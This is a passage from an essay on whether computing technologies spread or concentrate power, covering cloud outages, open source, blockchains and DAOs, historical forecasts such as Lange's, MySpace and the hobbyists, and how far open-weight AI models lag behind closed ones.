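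Large providers have plenty of spare machines, so a single broken server rarely matters. But they tend to run the same software under the same control system, and a mistake there can stop them all at once. In October 2025 a fault in how Amazon's cloud managed its domain names made hundreds of services unavailable, including Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal is open-source and run by a non-profit foundation, but its users couldn't send messages while the servers it rented from Amazon were down.

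Outages at large companies don't prove that small hosts would be more reliable. A large company can afford better engineers, and a thousand small hosts might be offline for more hours in total. But small hosts would mostly fail at different times, so a hospital and the police would be less likely to lose their systems on the same morning.

### Peer production

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and share. Benkler based a much wider forecast on its success. In *The Wealth of Networks*, he argued that peer production, in which volunteers choose their own tasks and share the results, would become a third way of organising work alongside firms and markets, and sometimes do better than them.

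He argued that volunteers who pick their own tasks have better information, because they already know what they can do and what interests them. A manager has to find out who is good at what, and a market needs a price and a contract for each piece of work. Volunteering suits an encyclopaedia much better than a novel, because the project must divide into independent pieces, some of them small enough for someone with a spare hour, and the results must take little effort to check and combine.

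Wikipedia is the clearest success. Microsoft closed its own encyclopaedia, Encarta, in 2009, and Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012. The English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles, and a non-profit foundation still runs it. Linux, an operating system that a Finnish student began in 1991, runs on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers, most cloud servers and, in modified form, every Android phone. Hardly any business analyst in 1995 would have predicted the success of either project.

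Benkler also bet on his forecast, against the writer Nicholas Carr, in 2006. Benkler expected that within five years most of the leading sites would rely on volunteers, while Carr expected them to rely on paid contributors. In 2012 each claimed to have won. They had not agreed how to count sites such as YouTube and Facebook, where unpaid users supply most of the material but a company owns the site and sells the advertising.

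### How companies absorbed open source

Large companies could use Linux, so they didn't have to defeat it. Benkler noted that IBM was already earning more from Linux-related services than from licensing its patents. Companies then hired Linux programmers. By the Linux Foundation's count, unpaid developers made about 15 percent of the changes to the core of Linux in 2012 and about 8 percent in 2017. Most Linux maintainers now do this work as part of their jobs, and their employers influence which parts of Linux get attention.

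Android shows how a company can control an open product through a closed one that goes with it. Anyone may copy and change Android's basic code, but a phone without Google's app store is hard to sell in most countries. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because Google made phone makers that wanted the store promise not to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android. A court later reduced the fine slightly but upheld most of the decision.

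Programmers have come to depend on one company's website, GitHub. Most of them track changes to their code with Git, a program in which every copy of a project contains its full history, so nobody needs a central server. They nevertheless gathered on GitHub, where they can find projects, report faults and build a reputation. Microsoft bought it in 2018 for $7.5 billion. A project can move its code elsewhere in minutes, but its discussions and audience are much harder to move.

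The right to copy the code gives users some protection. In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, a popular search program, restricted its licence because Amazon was selling the program as a cloud service. Amazon took the last open version and continued developing it under another name. Customers still had a free version of the program, although it took a company as large as Amazon to maintain it.

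### Developers and users

Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that the open-source movement missed its original political goal of freeing computer users and freed developers instead. He quotes the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, who wrote in 2013 that "there is no free software".

Kelkar explains that in the early decades of computing, users and developers were often the same people. A laboratory that bought a computer usually had to write or adapt its own programs, so manufacturers supplied the source code. AT&T licensed the Unix operating system to universities for as little as $150, and the universities rewrote it to suit their needs. Most of today's users can't program, so the right to change the code is of little direct use to them. Kelkar thinks no one is to blame for this, because the world changed around the movement. He warns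 supporters of open-weight AI models that they too share a method but haven't agreed on whom it should free.

Cloud computing widened the gap. The main licence for Linux requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changed code. A company that runs its modified version only on its own servers is not distributing it, so it does not have to share the changes. Its customers use the software without having a copy they could inspect, change or keep.

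Kelkar's conclusion needs some qualification, because users have gained indirectly. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist, and some of that saving surely reaches customers. People who can't code can also use free programs such as Firefox and VLC. But lower prices don't give users control over the products. Of the four senses of "democratise", open source has mainly widened the ability to build.

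### The forecast repeated for blockchains

In *Life After Google* (2018), George Gilder forecast that blockchains would end the dominance of companies like Google. He had made a similar forecast about television in 1990. Google's advertising revenue was about $116 billion in 2018 and has more than doubled since.

By this time the Web's history was well known, and supporters of blockchains often cited it. In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) describe how a few technology giants came to dominate an open Internet, then suggest that blockchains could let others compete with them again. They are more careful than Gilder and devote much of their chapter to what has gone wrong.

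In *It Isn't About The Technology* (2018), a post on DSHR's Blog, the computer engineer David Rosenthal explained why he expected the forecast to fail again. A few companies dominate the Web for economic reasons, and those reasons also apply to new decentralised technologies. His example was Diaspora, an open social network with no central owner, which had just under 60,000 active users after about six years, while Facebook had 1.37 billion daily users. Rosenthal argued that even a much better Diaspora would have failed, because Facebook could have copied its features or bought out its developers.

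Blockchains have one advantage over Diaspora because they pay people to take part. Bitcoin, the first, is a record of payments that thousands of computers each keep in full. About every ten minutes, one of the machines competing to solve a mathematical puzzle wins the right to add a block of payments and collects a reward. The other computers check the block and reject it if it breaks the rules. Bitcoin has worked this way since 2009 without a company in charge, so the forecast was right about this layer, which it had described most precisely.

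### Who mines, who holds the coins and who votes

Miners with more computing power solve the puzzle more often, so small miners have very uneven incomes. The network produces about 52,560 blocks a year, so someone with a millionth of its computing power would win on average once in 19 years. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their power and share the rewards. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, found nearly half of all blocks.

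A group with more than half the computing power could block other people's payments or reverse its own recent ones. But the pools don't own most of the machines, and miners can move to another pool within minutes. When the pool GHash.io briefly reached about half of the network's computing power in June 2014, enough miners left to bring its share down. Because miners could leave easily, the pool's power was limited, as expected from Nottingham's test.

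The supply of mining machines is much more concentrated. In a 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, one Chinese manufacturer, Bitmain, accounted for 82 percent of the market and its nearest rival for 15 percent. Those two shares alone give an index of about 6,950. A miner can leave a pool by changing a setting, but replacing a warehouse of machines is expensive, and there are few other suppliers.

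Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, stopped using puzzles in 2022. People now deposit its currency as a guarantee of honest behaviour, and their chance of adding a block depends on the size of their deposit. One service, Lido, managed about a quarter of all deposits in 2025, but it spreads them across many operators, so it has less control than that figure suggests. The 2022 change needed a coordinated effort by the community, which most people thought benign. Nottingham takes this as evidence that some group has to organise changes to the rules even when nobody runs the network.

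Most newcomers don't use a blockchain directly. They open an account with an exchange, which holds their coins much as a bank would. Binance handled about 40 percent of ordinary trading on the ten largest exchanges in July 2025, according to the data company CoinGecko. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. The blockchains had recorded every transfer correctly, but this didn't help customers whose coins FTX had already spent. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, went offline when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, while Bitcoin itself kept running.

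The most ambitious attempt to disperse power is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that makes decisions by online vote under rules written into software. Members usually vote with tokens, which people can buy, so influence depends on wealth. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 percent of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary companies.

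When turnout is low, a small share of the tokens is enough to control a vote. If holders of 6.3 percent of the tokens vote, anyone with more than 3.15 percent can win alone. A "large" voter may own as little as 0.3 percent of all tokens, so the figure of 76.2 percent reflects who votes more than who owns the organisation. The other holders could outvote the large voters but seldom try. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal sending some of its funds to a vault that Humpy controlled. Many members called it an attack, although the software had counted the votes correctly.

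## Forecasts that erred the other way, and forecasters who were right

People remember the forecasts of Gilder, Barlow and Gates partly because they failed, and it is just as easy to collect forecasts that failed in the opposite direction. The three men's errors therefore don't show that computer networks always concentrate power or that any forecast of dispersal is naive. Tait (2016), in *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet*, lists mostly doubters. One was Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, who predicted in a column that the Internet would collapse in 1996, and later blended a copy of the column with water and ate it.

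A fairer test starts with a list written before the outcomes were known. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication. These were forecasts of inventions, though, and a good record on them is weak evidence about forecasts of who will hold power. A rougher check is to look for forecasts of concentration that failed and forecasts of dispersal that came true.

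### Lange's computer

In the 1930s the economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that a socialist state could not set sensible prices, because it would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could imitate a market by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that he would now give a simpler answer, which was that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". He described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

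Lange had a reasonable complaint about markets, which is that trial and error can overshoot. Suppose people want 120 − 2p units of a good at price p, and factories supply 4p. The two are equal at a price of 20. If the price changes each month by k times the shortage, then

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + k(120 − 6pₙ)

Starting from 10 with k = 0.1, the price goes to 16, 18.4 and 19.4, and settles. With k = 0.4, it goes to 34, 0.4 and 47, and never settles. In a real economy, people lose money and jobs during such swings, but a computer can work through them without hurting anyone.

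He also admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer, and he kept the market for consumer goods. But he was far too optimistic about speed. Solving n equations in the ordinary way takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic steps. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s did about 3 million steps a second, so it could solve roughly 165 equations in a second. The economist Alec Nove later put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million. Solving that many equations would have taken the same machine around 12 million years, and would take the fastest machines today about 20 minutes.

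Since faster computers have not revived central planning, speed was probably not the main obstacle. By 1945 Hayek had moved on to a different objection, that planners lack the knowledge held by people on the spot. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) uses this objection to explain why Soviet planners could manage standardised production but floundered when technology was uncertain. Factory managers also had good reason to hide what they could produce, because an honest answer would bring a higher target the next year. Planners therefore could not rely on the numbers in the equations, which Lange took as given.

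The centre was also less united than he assumed. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network for Soviet planning in 1962, but in 1970 the Politburo declined to fund it in full. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries, which did not want to share control of their information.

### AOL Time Warner

In January 2000 AOL, the largest American Internet provider, agreed to buy Time Warner, which owned CNN, a film studio, magazines and cable lines to about 13 million homes. Consumer groups and competitors such as Disney feared that one company would control both what Americans watched and the connection they watched it on. That May, Time Warner gave them an example by taking Disney's ABC network off its cable systems in 3.5 million homes for more than a day during a dispute over terms. Regulators approved the merger only after the companies agreed to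 open their cables to competing Internet providers and accepted limits on new instant messaging services.

The merged company lost almost $99 billion in 2002, mostly from writing down the value of its businesses, and it spun AOL off in 2009. AOL's strength had been its 20 million or more subscribers, but most of them connected by dial-up. When they moved to broadband, they bought it from a cable or telephone company and no longer needed AOL. The forecasters had correctly measured AOL's hold on its customers but assumed that hold would survive a change of technology.

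They also overestimated what a company gains by keeping its programmes to itself. CNN reached about 80 million homes, and restricting it to Time Warner's own cable customers would have lost it more than four-fifths of its audience. The case is less clear because nobody knows how the company would have behaved without the regulators' conditions, but those conditions can't explain why its subscribers left.

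### MySpace

In 2007 John Barrett, research director of the consultancy Parks Associates, argued in TechNewsWorld's *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly* that social networking would end up with one important site. A natural monopoly is a market that a single supplier can serve better than several. Barrett cited the network effect and said people would not want to fill in and update profiles on several sites. He also cited survey data from August 2006, in which about 70 percent of the people who used Yahoo's social network also used others, mainly MySpace. The pattern was similar for Facebook. Only MySpace had many users who used no other network, so he expected its competitors to remain marginal.

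MySpace did look very strong in 2007, when, according to Thelwall's *Social Networks, Gender and Friending*, it apparently passed Google as the site Americans visited most. But Silicon Republic's *MySpace scrabbles to hold top position* reported that Facebook's share of visitors had risen from 10.59 to 16.03 percent in a year. Facebook overtook MySpace in the United States in 2009. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold the site for about $35 million in 2011.

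Barrett's survey was already going out of date when he used it, because Facebook opened to the general public only in September 2006. He also misread the overlap between the two sites. If most Facebook users were also on MySpace, they could move gradually from one to the other without losing touch with anyone. Total membership also mattered less than he thought, because a student wants to find a few hundred classmates, and Facebook had grown by signing up one university at a time.

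There was also a precedent, since MySpace had itself displaced a leader. Wilkinson and Thelwall's *Social network site changes over time* lists Friendster, MySpace and Facebook as the most popular networks in turn. Barrett was closer to right about the structure of the market than about which company would win. Facebook became far larger than MySpace had ever been, and its owner bought Instagram and WhatsApp. But in November 2025 a US judge rejected the government's claim that the company held a monopoly, partly because it had to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

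In *My prediction*, Stilgherrian (2007) correctly predicted in August of that year that Facebook would beat MySpace in the long run. However, his recipe for success on the Internet was to grow wildly and then sell out to someone like Murdoch, as MySpace had done and Facebook never did.

### The hobbyists who were mostly right

In the early 1970s most computers were mainframes, large shared machines that companies and universities owned and specialists ran. IBM had roughly 70 percent of the business. In 1972 the first issue of a Californian newsletter, People's Computer Company, complained that people mostly used computers to control other people instead of freeing them. Ted Nelson, in his book *Computer Lib* (1974), and the members of the Homebrew Computer Club, which first met in 1975, took up the same cause. They expected small machines to end the specialists' control of computing.

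This forecast of dispersal largely came true. The Altair, a kit that hobbyists assembled, cost about $400 in 1975, while a large mainframe cost millions. By 2000 about half of American households had a computer. IBM lost $8 billion in 1993.

Low cost was necessary but would not have been enough. Owning a small computer also meant that no department could refuse a request, read the files or charge by the hour. If time on a shared machine cost $20 an hour, a $3,000 small computer with a disk drive would pay for itself after 150 hours, and every hour after that would be nearly free.

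The small computer was also useful by itself. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, let an accountant change one figure in a budget and see all the totals update. It worked just as well if nobody else had a copy. Gilder based his forecast about television on this success, but a film-maker with a cheap computer still needs viewers, and a seller still needs buyers. Cheap machines freed people from the computer department because people could do that work alone. This matters when comparing today's AI systems with mainframes.

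According to Frey, American antitrust action also helped open the market, partly by pressing IBM to sell its software separately from its machines. IBM later bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, which allowed other manufacturers to make compatible machines.

The success was incomplete, because control moved to the maker of the operating system. A US court found in 1999 that Microsoft's share of operating systems for such computers had been at least 95 percent for the previous couple of years. That share alone gives a concentration index of 9,025, higher than the figure for IBM's 70 percent of mainframes. Still, a Microsoft customer in 1999 could write and run programs without asking Microsoft, while most mainframe users had needed to ask their computer department.

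### Winner on computer romantics

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, attacked four assumptions he found in computer enthusiasts' writing: that people were short of information, that information was knowledge, that knowledge was power, and that wider access to information would make society more equal. He challenged the first two by citing the US Army, which was turning away recruits because they could not read its manuals. More libraries would not have helped them. He challenged the third by pointing out that a person can be well informed and still unable to act.

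His best argument was about relative power. He wrote that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than owning a hang glider makes them a match for the Air Force. Gilder missed this point about surveillance six years later. Winner was asking whether citizens would gain power relative to governments and corporations that could buy better computers, so his argument doesn't contradict the hobbyists, who wanted independence from the people who ran the mainframe and had mostly got it.

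He expected large transnational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces to benefit most. *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger and colleagues, which he cited, had found that powerful groups adapted computers to keep control. He also foresaw that electronic banking, shopping and mail would leave records that made people easy to monitor, even if nobody misused the systems.

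Winner compared the enthusiasts with predecessors such as Joseph Hart, who in 1924 called electricity "a decentralizing form of power" that would end the centralisation of the steam age. Elon University lists similar nineteenth-century forecasts that the telephone would help democracy and grassroots organisers and let people move out of the cities. It also notes that AT&T went on to dominate American telephone service until the government broke it up in 1984. These examples show that enthusiasm for a new technology was poor evidence that it would spread power, but they do not prove that dispersal always fails, since Winner chose them to make a point.

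He was wrong about who would gain power. He predicted that those who already had it would gain more, but much of it went to Google, Amazon and Facebook, which did not exist in 1984, while newspapers, record companies and travel agents lost a great deal. He imagined people online receiving information and sending back quick responses, not publishing to strangers. His forecast also had no dates or quantities, so it was as hard to check as most of those he criticised. He accepted that a deliberate political effort could produce a more equal result, but complained that the enthusiasts seldom proposed such an effort.

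### Barbrook and Cameron on who would be left out

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster argued that a mixture of hippie distrust of the state and business faith in markets rested on bad history. American taxpayers had paid for much of the early work on computers and the Internet, and amateurs had contributed a good deal without pay, so people who credited entrepreneurs alone would expect too much from markets. Barbrook and Cameron thought that without public action the network would serve large companies and a well-paid class of technical workers.

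Like Lessig a few years later, they did not believe the technology would guarantee anyone's freedom. But they expected the poor to suffer mainly by exclusion, because telephone companies would neglect poor districts and people there could not afford the service. Price did keep many people offline for years. But the largest companies eventually gained power by including almost everyone, usually for free, and earning money from advertisers. Someone looking for a widening gap in access would have missed this.

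Barbrook and Cameron's example of a better way was Minitel, an online service for which the French telephone authority had given away millions of terminals. Minitel succeeded in the 1980s, but its owner closed it in 2012, and public investment in Europe did not produce a rival to Google or Facebook.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur explained how concentration could arise among equals. In a paper published in 1989 he imagined two new technologies, A and B, which nobody owns. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also value a technology more if other people already use it. For a customer who prefers B,

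value of A = a + r × n(A)

value of B = b + r × n(B)

where b is greater than a, n is the number of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is the benefit that each of them adds. This customer will choose A, against their own taste, once

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/r

Suppose a customer who prefers B values it at $10 and A at $8, and each existing user of a technology adds 10 cents to its value. Then A needs a lead of more than 20 users to win that customer. Until one side has such a lead, each new customer is equally likely to move the gap by one in either direction. Sooner or later one technology gets 21 ahead, which takes 21² = 441 customers on average, and after that everyone chooses it. If existing users add no value (r = 0), the market stays split roughly in half.

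Nobody in this model cheats, and neither technology has to be better. At the start, a forecaster could be almost certain that one of them would win and still have only an even chance of naming it. Barrett would have done better to predict that there would be a winner without naming it. Hindman's account of the compounding advantages of large websites belongs to the same tradition.

The model is less reliable for predicting how long a win lasts. Its customers choose once and never leave, while MySpace users could keep their account and open another elsewhere. In a 1996 article for Harvard Business Review, Arthur allowed for this by saying that technologies come in waves, so a company that lost one could prepare for the next. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also disputed the usual examples of a worse technology winning. VHS tapes, for instance, could record for longer than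 Betamax tapes, and many buyers cared about recording time.

In 1994 the lawyer Gary Reback, with advice from Arthur, warned the US government that Microsoft could extend its hold on personal computers to online commerce. The next year the government opposed Microsoft's purchase of the finance software company Intuit, and Microsoft dropped the deal. Microsoft kept its hold on the desktop but never dominated online shopping, search or phones. Antitrust action may have held it back, but increasing returns also helped its competitors once they were ahead in their own markets.

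### Shapiro and Varian on switching

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian turned this economics into advice for managers in *Information Rules* (1998). They stressed increasing returns, network effects and the trouble customers have leaving a product they already use. Their rule of thumb was that a company can earn from an existing customer about as much as it would cost to switch that customer to a competitor, plus the value of any other advantage the company has.

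Suppose changing email providers causes a customer $50 worth of trouble and costs the new provider $25 to set up the account. A competitor with an equally good service has to spend $75 to win this customer, so the current provider can earn up to $75 extra before a competitor would profit from luring the customer away. With 100 million customers, that comes to as much as $7.5 billion. This calculation is more useful than a general suspicion of large companies because it also shows when they should be weak, since the extra profit is zero if switching is free and the products are equal.

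Shapiro and Varian underestimated how long a monopoly would last, whereas Arthur's model overestimated it. They described an information economy of "temporary monopolies" in which an upstart would probably topple the current leader quite soon. Google, where Varian later became chief economist, was founded the year their book came out and still had about 90 percent of the world's searches in 2024. Switching costs explain little of that, since anyone can type a different address. In 2021, Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion to be the default search engine for their customers.

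### Pool's telephone forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the model for the first Elon study, covered 65 years of predictions. Book and Frontani report that Pool thought the best forecasters analysed the market and the technology together.

Alexander Graham Bell told investors in an 1878 letter that he expected wires to run from homes and shops to a central office that could connect any two of them. Linking 1,000 subscribers directly to one another would take 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 lines, but with a central office it takes 1,000. People could afford Bell's design, and whoever owned the central office would plainly have a strong position. By contrast, the people who thought the telephone would defeat crime were mostly journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or police.

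Knowing how the telephone worked was not enough to predict how people would use it. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight*, many able people expected it to become a broadcasting medium. In 1893 a Hungarian entrepreneur, Theodore Puskas, started a service that sent news and concerts over telephone lines and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later delivered the same kind of programming without wires.

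Pool's finding fits some of the forecasts about computers. Malone and his colleagues considered the falling cost of coordination and studied airline reservations closely, and they saw that whoever ran an electronic market could charge for it. Shapiro and Varian also understood both the technology and the economics. Negroponte knew the technology very well but said little about the economics of media companies.

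But the finding does not separate the right forecasts from the wrong ones very well. Gilder had figures for chip prices and a newspaper chain's printing costs, and Barrett had a theory of networks and a survey of users. Lange was a leading economist. Winner analysed neither markets nor machines in detail, yet he was right about a good deal. The hobbyists understood small computers but had hardly studied the market for them. In a study that Book and Frontani cite, high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate which technologies would succeed.

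One problem with Pool's test is that a critic who knows the result can always call a failed forecast's analysis incomplete, since the forecast must have missed something about the technology, the market or the law. Gilder's market analysis looks poor now because he did not ask whether advertisers would leave newspapers, but it might have looked shrewd if they had stayed. A proper test would need judges to grade the reasoning without knowing what had happened. Book and Frontani also contradict themselves, writing in one place that Pool found little market analysis in the telephone forecasts and in another that economics featured in most of them.

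Pool knew these problems and wrote that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction", according to American Heritage. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) repeats his explanation of why even a sensible forecaster will often be wrong. If three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was wrong, because the other two had a combined probability of 0.6.

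His own forecasts leaned towards dispersal. In 1983 he wrote, in a passage Etheredge quotes, that the future would depend on "a creative potential that inheres in the new technologies" rather than on laws or central planning. He expected the nation-state and large bureaucracies to begin to change as communications improved. There are now more nation-states than when he died in 1984, partly because the Soviet Union broke up. He was one of the few social scientists to forecast that breakup.

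## The claim that open-weight models will spread frontier capability

The hobbyists of the 1970s were mostly right because a small computer was useful by itself, without anyone else's permission. Supporters of open-weight AI models now make a similar argument. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machine and change it, and the developer can't take it back. Supporters expect this to spread the abilities of frontier models far beyond the few companies that train them. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by only months. It is less clear how much power this spreads. A few months matter a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others, and users depend on a fairly small number of companies to publish the next model.

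### From the "no moat" memo to Mozilla's report

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody leaked its weights. That spring Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, wrote a memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May. Sernau argued that amateurs were overtaking both companies. The amateurs used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers, so one person could adapt LLaMA on a home computer in an evening. He wrote that hobbyists were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought few people would pay for a restricted product if a free one was as good.

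Some of his evidence was weak. He included a chart that put one adapted model, Vicuna, at 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by another AI model. Later that month, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that imitations of this kind copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but did little to close the gap in accuracy. Open models did catch up eventually, but mainly because large companies trained much bigger ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). That makes it more than 200 times the size of the models Sernau admired, and too large for any hobbyist to train.

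In a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He compared closed AI models with the commercial versions of Unix that Linux had displaced. He acknowledged that openness also served Meta's interests, since Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models and he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's AI as it already depended on Apple's rules for phones. He also predicted that, starting in 2025, Meta's Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well short of that.

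Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives the fullest recent version of the claim in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal, all without needing anyone's permission. On 1 September 2026, the four best models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, were closed and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by about three points.

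Krikorian compares this with the browser wars, when, in his account, volunteers working in the open kept a single firm from controlling how people reached the Web. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95 percent of browser use in the early 2000s, and Firefox helped end that dominance. But Google's Chrome later overtook Firefox and now has around two-thirds of browser use. Most of Chrome's code is open, as Chromium, but Google still has the most influence over what goes into it. According to the personal blog post *State of the Browsers in 2026* (2026), Web developers now build for Chromium first. One important styling feature reached Firefox in December 2023, 16 months after Chrome. The browser wars are therefore good evidence that open software can break a monopoly, and fairly good evidence that another company may then take the monopolist's place.

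The political argument for open models is stronger in one respect, because it doesn't require them to be the best. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government can request them or a spy can steal them. She may also need a credit card from a bank the company trusts. A model on her own machine avoids both problems. Gladstein, who has helped train activists at the Human Rights Foundation, describes apps they have made for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the Internet is down. He accepts that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

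### Three months or six

The usual way to compare open-weight and closed models is by lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index. The closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, came 93 days earlier.

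The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a better open model, so figures from release days alone understate it. Even those figures show no steady fall. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

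The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), the average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag is six months.

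Open models' lag can be different for specialised abilities. In October 2026, Barry compared hacking skills for Epoch AI and found a longer lag of 6 to 7 months, reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a similar but wider range in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open models performed like closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

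The lag can vary by measure, even for one model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar at hacking to one from February 2026, which are lags of about six and four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it on the Intelligence Index to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite.

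The evidence is consistent with a lag of three to seven months. The lag is probably in the upper part of that range because, according to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are not public. Their developers may be tuning them to the public tests.

### What a lag of 4.4 months means

Mozilla's estimate is 4.4 months, and it concerns the length of task a model can complete. The data come from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has grown exponentially. If it doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

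ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla found that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead makes their task length 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times that of open models. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 had a task length of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would reach about 7 hours. Mozilla says either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours and neither is good enough for tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model with a 12-hour task length still fails half of its 12-hour tasks and completes some longer ones.

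The same lag leaves open models further behind when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could do tasks 2.8 times as long as open models could. With a doubling time of two months, the ratio would be 4.6. Open developers would have to cut their lag to 2.4 months to keep the ratio at 1.74 with a three-month doubling time.

One of the more optimistic findings comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. Developers of open models have clearly become better at catching up. But if closed models also began to improve twice as fast, open models would be as far behind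 in capability as before.

Mozilla's use of a single ratio also treats the lag as steady, which its other figures contradict. It found that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates held, the ratio would fall from 1.74 to 1 in just under 11 months, and open models would then pull ahead. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and a similar extrapolation from earlier in the year is a good reason not to rely on this one.

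### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin doubted it because the result changed when he repeated the exercise on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis published, including the index itself. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Much of the improvement had been in coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately. He wrote that, depending on the measure, you could predict parity by Christmas or a constant lag of five months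 that might be getting longer.

On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 on Raschka's measure and the best open one 337. This doesn't strictly test Dborin's line, because Raschka used the Progress Index. He chose it because Artificial Analysis changes the tests behind the Intelligence Index between versions. Those changes are another reason not to fit a long-run trend to that index. Still, a lag of 93 days is much closer to the flat average than to zero.

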